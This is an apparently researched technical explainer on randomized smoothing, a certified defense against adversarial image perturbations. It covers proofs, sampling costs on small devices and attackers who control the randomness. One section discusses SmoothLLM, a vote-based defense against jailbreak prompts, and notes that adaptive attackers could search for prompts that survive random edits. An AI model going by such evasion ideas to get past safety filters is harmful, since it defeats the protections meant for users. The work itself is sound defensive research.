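Randomized smoothing adds fresh random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. It comes with a proof, which most randomized defenses lack, that changing the picture by less than a certain amount won't change the label. Lécuyer and others introduced the method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the larger guarantee that most later work uses.

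### The theorem

Take any classifier $f$, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise disturbs the picture:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Every value in the picture gets its own independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that $f$ gives the most common label with probability at least $p_A$ and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same label for every changed picture $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

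$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 at 50%, 1.28 at 90% and 2.33 at 99%.

The other labels together have a probability of at most $1-p_A$, so it is always safe to use that value for $p_B$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(1-p) = -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the formula becomes

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

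With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A$ at least 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. The short formula gives a smaller radius than the full formula when the remaining votes are spread over many labels. If the runner-up had a probability of at most 2%, the full formula would give 0.83.

More noise increases the radius only if the base classifier still predicts the top class often enough. If doubling $\sigma$ to 1 lowered $p_A$ from 90% to 74%, the radius would still be 0.64. Ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

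### The worst possible classifier

The proof asks how badly a base classifier could behave, given only that it labels at least 90% of the noisy copies correctly. When the attacker adds $\delta$ to the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$. Some points become more likely and others less. For a point $z$, the ratio of the new probability density to the old one is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

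which rises steadily in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore puts all its errors as far as possible in that direction. Its boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to $\delta$, with the correct label on the near side (a half-space) and a wrong label on the far side. This is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.

For a half-space, only the position along $\delta$ matters, so the problem becomes one-dimensional. The boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original picture, and the attack moves the center of the cloud toward it by $\|\delta\|_2$. The correct label's share of the copies becomes

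$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

It stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the radius. In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the shares are:

| Length of the change | Lowest possible share for the correct label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 0.2 | 81.1% |
| 0.4 | 68.5% |
| 0.6 | 53.3% |
| 0.64 | 50.0% |
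| 0.8 | 37.5% |

Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the radius without knowing more about the classifier, because the half-space is itself a possible base classifier and a change just beyond $R$ fools it. A real network is unlikely to be that vulnerable in every direction, so its smoothed version may resist larger changes than the certificate covers.

### From votes to a certificate

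Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' certification algorithm has four steps:

1. Classify a small pilot sample, 100 noisy copies in their experiments, and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify a much larger main sample of fresh copies, 100,000 in their experiments, and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ from the count. The bound may be wrong with a probability of at most $\alpha$, which they set to 0.1%.
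4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the bound for $p_A$. Otherwise abstain.

The main sample has to be fresh because the class that wins a vote tends to have been lucky in that vote, so counting the same copies again would overstate its probability.

Suppose that 9,100 of 10,000 main copies get the label "dog". The lower bound is then about 90.1%, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 0.64. With 91 of 100 copies, the share would be the same, but the bound would be only about 79% and the radius 0.40.

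The number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the bound is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, which for 100,000 copies is 99.993% and gives a radius of 3.8σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. This limit is why published certified accuracies fall abruptly to zero at some radius.

A device in ordinary use can skip certification and run a prediction step that needs less computation. This step classifies fewer copies and returns the most common label if that label is clearly ahead of the runner-up. If the vote is too close, the device abstains.

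### Why losing the weights doesn't matter

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier and covers every change shorter than $R$. An attacker who holds the weights can compute exact gradients, average them over thousands of draws and run the attack for as long as they like, but no adversarial example exists within the radius. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) likewise explains that a certificate limits how close the nearest adversarial example can be, whatever the search technique.

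Random transformations and diffusion purifiers failed because their scores depended on how well the attacker computed a gradient. The certificate does not have this problem, so the defender can publish the weights, the noise strength and the code. The weights still help an attacker whose changes exceed the certified radius, and they make it easy to find pictures with a small radius or none.

### What the proof assumes

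The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian with the stated strength and that the attacker cannot choose or predict it. The second assumption may fail on the attacker's own device. The vote must also count every copy, and changes to it that look harmless can break the proof.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some noisy copies before voting, such as those the network classifies with low confidence. If a system discards nine copies in ten and the network labels 90% of the rest "dog", the system reports a probability of 90%. But the theorem applies to the share of all copies that were both kept and labeled "dog", which is only 9%.

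Their simplest counterexample has a single input value and $\sigma = 1$. The classifier outputs 0 for negative values and 1 for positive ones, and the filter keeps only copies below −1 or above 1. At an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the kept copies are classified as 0. Putting the kept shares into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, yet the smoothed answer changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues also found such false radii in a released system that filters by confidence.

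Counting discarded copies in the total fixes the problem. In the counterexample, the two labels then have shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, and the full formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Processing every copy in the same way doesn't invalidate the certificate. For example, a system may clip noisy brightness values back to the allowed range, because the clipping counts as part of the base classifier.

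### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate does not help if the classifier's original label was wrong. It also covers only changes whose Euclidean length is less than the certified radius. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can change it by far more than 0.5 in Euclidean length, although a person would hardly notice.

An attacker can also make the classifier abstain with a change just inside the radius. In the example above, a change of length 0.6 could reduce the correct label's share to 53.3%. The ideal smoothed classifier would still be right, but 100 samples are too few to distinguish 53.3% from a tie, so a device that samples 100 copies would usually abstain. Where an abstention is as bad as an error, the defender should require a larger margin and accept a smaller radius.

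Finally, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be false because the sample was unlucky. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing the risk takes many more copies. The second claim seems overstated. With 9,100 votes out of 10,000, the allowed risk can be lowered from one in 1,000 to one in a million without more copies, and the radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. The reduction is larger when the vote is close to unanimous, but still modest.

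### Small changes to every pixel

Many attacks change every pixel slightly, so it matters what an ℓ2 radius means for an ℓ∞ budget. If the attacker changes all $d$ values by $\varepsilon$, the change has a Euclidean length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. An ℓ2 radius of $R$ therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

A 224 × 224 color picture has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of 0.5/388 ≈ 0.0013 to every value, or about a third of one brightness level (0.33/255). The usual budget of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies voted the same way, certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white.

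A better choice of noise can't fix this. Suppose a classifier looks only at average brightness. Noise with a standard deviation of 127 levels on each value mostly cancels in the average, leaving a standard deviation of a third of a level. An attacker who brightens every value by a third of a level moves the average by the same amount, because these changes don't cancel. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, use a classifier of this kind to prove that the certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for any noise that is independent and identically distributed across values.

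Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extend the result to every noise distribution. Noise that guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for all base classifiers must have variance that grows linearly with $d$ in 99% of its coordinates. They conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing by $\sqrt d$ is close to the best that smoothing can do.

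Higher resolution is less of a problem than these results suggest. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Shrinking a picture from 224 to 56 pixels per side averages each block of 16 pixels into one, which cuts the noise to a quarter. A classifier that works at 56 pixels can therefore handle four times as much noise at 224, and its ℓ2 radius is four times as large. Since $\sqrt d$ is also four times as large, the guaranteed change per pixel stays the same.

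The limits also apply only to proofs that use no information about the classifier except its vote shares. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests collecting more information about the classifier to avoid these limits. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) compares such certificates with a perfect one, which uses full information about the classifier.

### Better denoisers

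When Cohen and colleagues published their results, smoothing was the only certified defense that anyone had gotten to work on full-size ImageNet images. Their method certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 3, it certified 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images was 44%.

Most of the later progress comes from denoised smoothing, which cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. The theorem allows any base classifier, so $f$ can be a denoiser followed by a classifier. The defender can then use an existing classifier that was never trained on noisy inputs. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and others used a diffusion model as the denoiser. They scaled each noisy copy to match the diffusion timestep with the same noise level, then removed all the noise in a single pass.

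Diffusion purification uses the same kind of network but usually cleans only one copy of the input. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over thousands of copies, which makes the proof possible.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improve the match between the two networks. If $\epsilon$ is the true noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and $\hat\epsilon$ the denoiser's estimate, the cleaned picture is

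$$\hat x = x + \sigma(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon).$$

Any error in the estimate stays in the picture, multiplied by the noise strength, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. This problem is called covariate shift. Training the classifier on denoised pictures helps, but random noise rarely produces the worst errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore take random noise, adjust it by a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss, and train the classifier on the denoised result. This is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the noise instead of the picture.

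These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet:

| ℓ2 radius | Original smoothing, 2019 | Diffusion denoiser, existing classifier | Classifier trained on denoised pictures | Classifier trained on adjusted noise, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13% | 22% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each of their figures has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. The improvement since 2019 is far too large to be chance, though part of it comes from larger and better classifiers. The gain from adjusting the noise is less certain on ImageNet. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, adjusting the noise raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 57.0% to 62.8%. This is about the same as the 63.4% reached by SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that uses adversarial training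 and no denoiser.

### Noise chosen for each picture

A defender has to choose one noise strength $\sigma$ for all pictures. Stronger noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers accuracy. Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each picture breaks the proof, because a small change to the picture might also change the chosen $\sigma$.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the theorem still holds if $\sigma$ stays constant within the certified region. To guarantee this, they smooth the choice itself. A first network looks at noisy copies of the picture and votes on a noise strength, which gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which the choice can't change. A second network then classifies copies with the chosen noise and gives a radius $R_c$ as usual. The certified radius is the smaller of the two:

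$$R = \min(R_\sigma, R_c).$$

Either certificate may be false, so the two error probabilities add up. Sun and colleagues allow each stage an error probability of 0.05% to keep the total at 0.1%. They also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

On ImageNet, they compared their method with a diffusion denoiser at two fixed noise strengths:

| ℓ2 radius | Fixed, σ = 0.5 | Fixed, σ = 1.0 | Chosen for each picture |
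|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

At every radius, one of the fixed noise strengths does better than Sun and colleagues' method, even though they fine-tuned the classifier only for their own method. Their method's advantage is that a single system does fairly well at both small and large radii. It also beats Multiscale, the previous best method with variable noise, by 3 to 7 points at radii of 0.5 to 1.5. A defender who knows in advance which radius matters should probably use fixed noise, which also needs less computation.

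Their CIFAR-10 results show that certified accuracy can be far below the accuracy measured under attack. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, just enough to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on images this small, the method's certified accuracy is 8.83%. The best adversarially trained networks keep more than 70% accuracy under the strongest known attacks at that ℓ∞ budget. Some of the gap reflects the weakness of ℓ2 certificates against ℓ∞ changes, and some may reflect attacks that nobody has found yet.

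### A rival without randomness

Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt gives a certificate from a single run with no noise. It relies on the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in the input. If a two-class network decides by the sign of its output $F(x)$ and has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$, no change shorter than

$$\frac{|F(x)|}{K}$$

can alter the sign. With $K = 1$ and an output of 0.7, the radius is 0.7.

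Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a bound for the whole network, but for an ordinary network the product is far too large to be useful. LipNeXt uses only operations with a constant of 1. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. It mixes neighboring parts of the image by shifting some features one position over, and its nonlinear step takes the absolute value of some features. Keeping the matrices orthogonal had made large networks of this kind slow to train, but Hu and colleagues found a way to update the matrices with less computation and scaled the design to two billion parameters.

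On ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1, about 8 points more than earlier networks of its kind but less than half that of the smoothing methods. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 41.0%. A version trained for a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, reaches 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius.

The results are closer on CIFAR-10. When trained with additional generated pictures, LipNeXt is 92.7% accurate on unaltered pictures and certifies 68.6% at a radius of 0.28. Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed network certifies 69.6% at 0.25, but is only 75.2% accurate on unaltered pictures. The smoothed network certifies more at larger radii, with 62.8% at 0.5 compared with LipNeXt's 55.8% at 0.42.

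LipNeXt uses no random draws, so its certificates cannot be false by chance, and an attacker has no randomness to read or manipulate. This makes it a serious alternative to randomized smoothing for small radii on small images when the attacker owns the device.

### Votes over altered prompts

SmoothLLM applies the same idea to language models. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers break its safety rules. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of the adversarial text have changed. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that success rates decline gradually, and replaced the assumption with a small remaining probability of success. Both versions depend on how fragile a particular attack is, so neither covers every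 prompt as the Gaussian certificate covers every small change to a picture. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the vote, so their results are little evidence of safety against a weight holder, who could search for prompts that survive most random edits, much as EOT does with pictures. Attacks that rephrase a request in ordinary language already survive more edits than attacks that add a string of odd characters. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) reports that voting gives weaker guarantees than erasing parts of the prompt and rejecting it if any shortened version looks harmful, because a vote works only if most versions look harmful.

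## What smoothing costs on a phone or an embedded board

Randomized smoothing runs the network once for every noisy copy, so its running time depends almost entirely on the number of copies. That number also limits the radius. These are the radii at the usual 99.9% confidence, in multiples of the noise strength σ:

| Noisy copies | All copies agree | 90% of copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ |
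| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ |

With fewer than ten copies, nothing can be certified at this confidence, even if they all agree. When 90% agree, the certified radius can't exceed 1.28σ, so using more than 1,000 copies adds little. Very large samples mainly help with pictures on which nearly all copies agree.

### Voting, certifying and testing

A device that only has to give an answer can take a vote over about 100 noisy copies of a picture. The vote protects the picture within some radius, whether or not the device computes that radius. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, such a vote took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture and was 65% accurate. The system abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, compared with 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. If only two labels compete, the leading label needs at least 67 of 100 votes before the system answers,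 but only about 553 of 1,000.

Certifying a picture usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture on a desktop graphics card. A device has to certify a picture only if it acts on the certified radius, for instance by sending pictures with a small radius to a person for review.

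The developer can certify a test set once, on a server, before releasing the model, so the device does no certification work. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures would take over 1,500 hours on one such graphics card. The test-set result estimates what share of similar pictures the system protects, but not whether a particular picture is among them. It applies only if the device takes the vote, so it doesn't cover a phone that runs the network once per picture to save time.

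### Times on two small boards

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed full certification on a Jetson Orin Nano, an embedded board with a small graphics processor, and on a Raspberry Pi 4, which ran everything on its four processor cores. The pictures came from CIFAR-10. The last column assumes that time scales with the number of copies:

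| Board and network | 100,000 copies, measured | 100 copies, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 0.09 s |
| Jetson, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 0.03 s |
| Raspberry Pi, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 0.69 s |
| Raspberry Pi, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.24 s |

The estimates are probably somewhat low, because small batches use the hardware less efficiently. A vote still looks practical on both boards, at least for single pictures. A full certificate takes between half a minute and eleven and a half minutes, too slow for almost any interactive use.

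Larger images take longer to process. Cohen and colleagues' certification time rose about sevenfold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, though they also changed the network. A similar increase would bring the slowest vote in the table to about 5 seconds. The systems with the best certified accuracy also run a diffusion denoiser on every noisy copy, and one pass through the denoiser can take longer than a whole vote with a small classifier.

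Lin and colleagues didn't measure energy or test a phone. A Raspberry Pi 4 draws about 6 watts under full load, so computing the 690.9-second certificate would use roughly 1.2 watt-hours, or 8% of a typical phone battery. A 100-copy vote would use a thousandth of that. A phone's processor is more efficient, so a phone would probably use less energy for both.

### Accepting a smaller radius

The simplest way to save time is to certify with fewer copies and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured the loss on Cohen and colleagues' networks. These are the average radii with σ = 0.5:

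| Data | 25 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.119 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 |
| ImageNet | 0.148 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 |

Across all the noise strengths tested, cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13–19% on CIFAR-10 and 18–30% on ImageNet. Cutting it to 100 reduced the radius by about half on both datasets.

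Seferis and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for the share of the ideal radius that remains with $n$ copies:

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt n},$$

where $z$ is 3.09 at 99.9% confidence. The rule gives 95% for 10,000 copies, 84% for 1,000 and 49% for 100. It predicts the general trend well but is too optimistic for ImageNet, probably because it relies on a bell-curve approximation that fails when nearly all copies agree.

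### Stopping when the answer is clear

Using the same number of copies for every picture wastes time on some of them. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) choose the number for each picture. Their method first classifies a small pilot sample to get a rough range for the leading label's share. It then uses a precomputed table to find the smallest number of copies that should keep the radius within a chosen distance of the radius that the full number would give.

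Suppose σ is 0.5 and the acceptable loss of radius is 0.05. A picture on which 90% of copies agree needs only about 2,000 copies to come within 0.05 of the radius that 100,000 copies would give. A picture on which all copies agree needs about 67,000, because its radius is still growing quickly as copies are added. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues' method cut the certification time for a test set from 962 to 250 minutes with the same acceptable loss. It gave an average radius of 0.958, compared with 0.917 from cutting the sample equally for every picture in the same time.

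The published algorithm counts the pilot copies again in the final vote, although they have already influenced how many copies to draw, so the 0.1% limit on false certificates no longer holds exactly. Drawing a fresh final sample would fix this with a little extra computation.

Often the device only has to determine whether the radius exceeds a required value, so it could stop as soon as the answer is clear. But checking the ordinary bound after every copy and stopping at the first success would produce too many false certificates, because each check adds another chance of passing by luck.

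Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every moment simultaneously. One version checks only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and allows the $k$-th check an error probability of

$$\frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)}.$$

These probabilities add up to $\alpha$, however long the sampling continues.

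The other version uses a betting game. A required radius $r$ corresponds to a vote share of $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, which is 69% for a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1. The algorithm starts with one unit of play money and bets on whether each new copy will get the leading label, at odds that are fair if the true share is 69%. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most one in 1,000. If the balance gets that high, the algorithm can conclude that the true share isn't 69%, and the votes show whether it is higher or lower.

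Voráček compared both versions with an earlier adaptive scheme from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), which tries 100 copies, then 1,000, then 10,000 and finally 120,000. These are the average numbers of copies needed on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed stages | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Checks at powers of two | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
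| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

The betting method needs 531 to 2,169 copies instead of the standard 100,000. At the Jetson's speed with ResNet-110, those would take about half a second to two seconds. The only loss is the exact radius, which the device may not need.

These are averages, and a picture whose vote share is very close to the threshold can take far longer. An attacker who holds the weights could search for such pictures to slow the device down, so a real system needs a maximum number of copies, after which it stops without certifying the picture.

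Voráček also improves the standard bound by adding one random number to the calculation. If all 100 copies agree, this typically raises the radius from 1.50σ to about 1.55σ. This requires no extra runs of the network, but the device must protect one more random value.

### Certifying the version that ships

Developers often compress a network before putting it on a phone, for example by storing its weights as 8-bit integers. The compressed network is a different base classifier, so a certificate for the original doesn't automatically apply to it. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) shows how to transfer the certificate without starting again.

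Let $\zeta$ be an upper bound on how often the two networks disagree about a noisy copy. In the worst case, every disagreement costs the leading label a vote, so the compressed version has a certified radius of

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A - \zeta).$$

With 8-bit weights, the average $\zeta$ was 0.9% for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.6% for an ImageNet network. If $p_A$ is 90% and σ is 0.5, a $\zeta$ of 0.9% lowers the radius only from 0.64 to 0.62. If $p_A$ is 99.9%, the same $\zeta$ lowers it by a quarter. The method therefore samples the compressed network directly when the original vote was nearly unanimous.

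The saving comes from needing fewer samples to measure rare events precisely. In one of Ugare and colleagues' examples, estimating a probability near 5% to within half a percentage point takes 41,500 copies, while estimating one near 50% takes 216,900. They also store the seeds of the original noise, so they can compare the compressed network's answers with saved ones instead of running the original again. Certification became up to 4.1 times faster. This saves the developer time before release but doesn't reduce the phone's work.

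### Ensembles and a learned shortcut

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* also averages the outputs of several networks on each noisy copy. Noise affects the networks somewhat differently, so averaging cancels part of its effect. The ensemble then predicts the correct label on a larger share of the copies, which increases the certified radius. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 from 41.4% to 48.4%.

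Smoothing an ensemble is less attractive on a small device because every noisy copy has to pass through every network. A device that can run 500 passes could send 100 copies through five networks or 500 copies through one. If all copies agree, the certified radius is 1.5σ with five networks and 2.2σ with one. The ensemble is worthwhile only if the single network's votes are divided enough for averaging to make a large difference.

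Park and colleagues avoid sampling on the device. They classify 10,000 noisy copies of each training picture in advance, then train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the unaltered picture in a single pass. On a separate set of pictures, they measure how much the surrogate overestimates the shares, and subtract a safety margin from all later predictions. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy certified with 10,000 copies. The method had saved as much computation as the preparation required after 50,000 to 100,000 pictures, which a popular app would reach quickly.

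However, the main results allow a 25% chance of error, compared with the usual 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures, which isn't true of pictures an attacker has altered. A certificate for the original picture covers a full vote on the altered one, but the device runs the surrogate instead. The surrogate is an ordinary network that someone who holds the weights can attack with PGD. The method may suit a developer who wants to monitor robustness on normal inputs, but it doesn't protect the surrogate's answers from attack.

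### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues report much larger savings on the device itself, and say that their method works on networks that were never trained on noisy pictures. It replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that the network computes just before its last layer, and $J$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels. For small noise $\epsilon$,

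$$\phi(x+\epsilon) \approx \phi(x) + J\epsilon.$$

If this were exact, Gaussian noise on the pixels would produce Gaussian noise on the logits. With last-layer weights $W$, the logits would have mean $\mu = W\phi(x)$ and covariance

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2\, W J J^{\top} W^{\top},$$

to which Lin and colleagues add terms for uncertainty about the weights. A formula called the Laplace bridge then converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of class probabilities. For $K$ classes, its parameters are

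$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{\Sigma_{kk}}\Big(1 - \frac{2}{K} + \frac{e^{\mu_k}}{K^2}\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-\mu_l}\Big).$$

The method draws 100,000 such lists and counts how often the leading class has the highest probability. It puts this count into the usual formula for the radius. Drawing ten numbers takes far less time than running a network, so certification is much faster:

| Board and network | Laplace-bridged | Speed-up over 100,000 copies | 1,000 real copies, estimated |
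|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson, ResNet-110 | 2.8 s | 33× | 0.92 s |
| Jetson, SqueezeNet | 1.2 s | 28× | 0.33 s |
| Raspberry Pi, SqueezeNet | 1.4 s | 494× | 6.9 s |
| Raspberry Pi, ShuffleNet | 0.9 s | 267× | 2.4 s |

The accuracy figures cast serious doubt on the certificate. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the Laplace-bridged method reports 85.4% certified accuracy at radius 0 for a ResNet-110 trained without noise, while direct sampling certifies 8.4% on a network trained the same way. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because direct sampling with 100,000 noisy copies measures the vote share to within about half a percentage point. For roughly 77% of the pictures, the Laplace-bridged method certifies that the correct label wins more than half of the noisy copies when it wins about half or fewer, although the method's stated error limit is 0.1%.

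The linear approximation is the likely cause. It holds for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 picture a Euclidean distance of about 28. For example, suppose a classifier with a single input value $x$ outputs "dog" when the score $0.01 - x^2$ is positive, which means for $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1. At $x = 0$ the score is positive and its slope is zero, so the linear approximation predicts "dog" for every noisy copy, but only 16% of copies with σ = 0.5 fall within that interval.

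So the calculation describes a smoothed version of the linear approximation, not of the network. The certificate is not valid even for that smoothed approximation, because the smoothing theorem compares the votes of a single base classifier at the original and the altered picture, and the device makes a new approximation for every picture.

Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the Laplace bridge, the step from the Gaussian to the Dirichlet distribution. The bound applies when the covariance is small and contains a constant that they don't compute. It doesn't cover the error of the linear approximation. They also found that training on noisy pictures slightly lowered their method's certified accuracy, and they suggest that the approximation fits networks trained this way less well. For real smoothing, the same training raises certified accuracy from 8.4% to 63.4%.

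An attack would be a more direct test. The Laplace-bridged scores are centered on the network's ordinary output, so the label should nearly always match the unprotected network's. He and colleagues fooled an unprotected CIFAR-10 network with changes of average length 0.11, yet Lin and colleagues report 81.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Running PGD within that radius would probably produce many counterexamples, but Lin and colleagues don't report doing so.

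A developer can get a valid certificate in comparable time by training the network on noisy pictures and sampling fewer copies. On the Jetson, sampling 1,000 real copies would take about a third as long as the Laplace-bridged method. On the Raspberry Pi, it would take three to five times as long as that method. Sampling 100 copies there would be faster than the Laplace-bridged method, but the certified radius would be about half what 10,000 copies give.

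## Who controls the randomness on the attacker's own device

Randomized defenses assume that the attacker has to choose a picture before knowing the random draw. Whether this is true depends on whose device makes the draw.

The usual tests measure an attack on another person's phone, which draws its random values after the attacker's image arrives. In this setting, the certificate from randomized smoothing holds, and the attacker needs expectation over transformation (EOT) if the randomness is strong.

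If the phone belongs to the attacker, the assumption may fail. The owner can submit the picture repeatedly, and may be able to read or set the state of the random number generator. Some owners can also change the app's code. The protection that remains depends on how far the owner can go:

| What the attacker can do | Attack needed | Robustness left | Smoothing certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send one picture to another person's device | PGD, with EOT if the randomness is strong | As measured in the usual tests | Valid |
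| Retry, with a fresh draw each time | The same | Falls with every try | Valid, but any single vote can go wrong by chance |
| Read the draw before choosing the picture | Ordinary PGD | That of the model with its noise fixed | Not valid for a small sample of noise |
| Choose the draw | Often no change to the picture | None to rely on | Not valid |
| Change the model, the vote or the answer | None | None | Not valid |

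### Trying again

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the attacker's gain from repetition the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a random classifier labels a picture correctly with probability $p$, its chance of being right $N$ times in a row is $p^N$. With a 5% chance of error per try, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker only needs some sign of whether the last try worked, not a gradient.

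Lucas and colleagues compared ordinary randomized smoothing with a frozen version, which resets its seed before every prediction and so always uses the same noise. On average, the frozen version is no more accurate on the first try, because its fixed noise is itself a random draw, but submitting the same picture again gives the same answer. On CIFAR-10, repeated tries made the random version less accurate than the frozen one for every number of noisy copies tested, including the usual 100.

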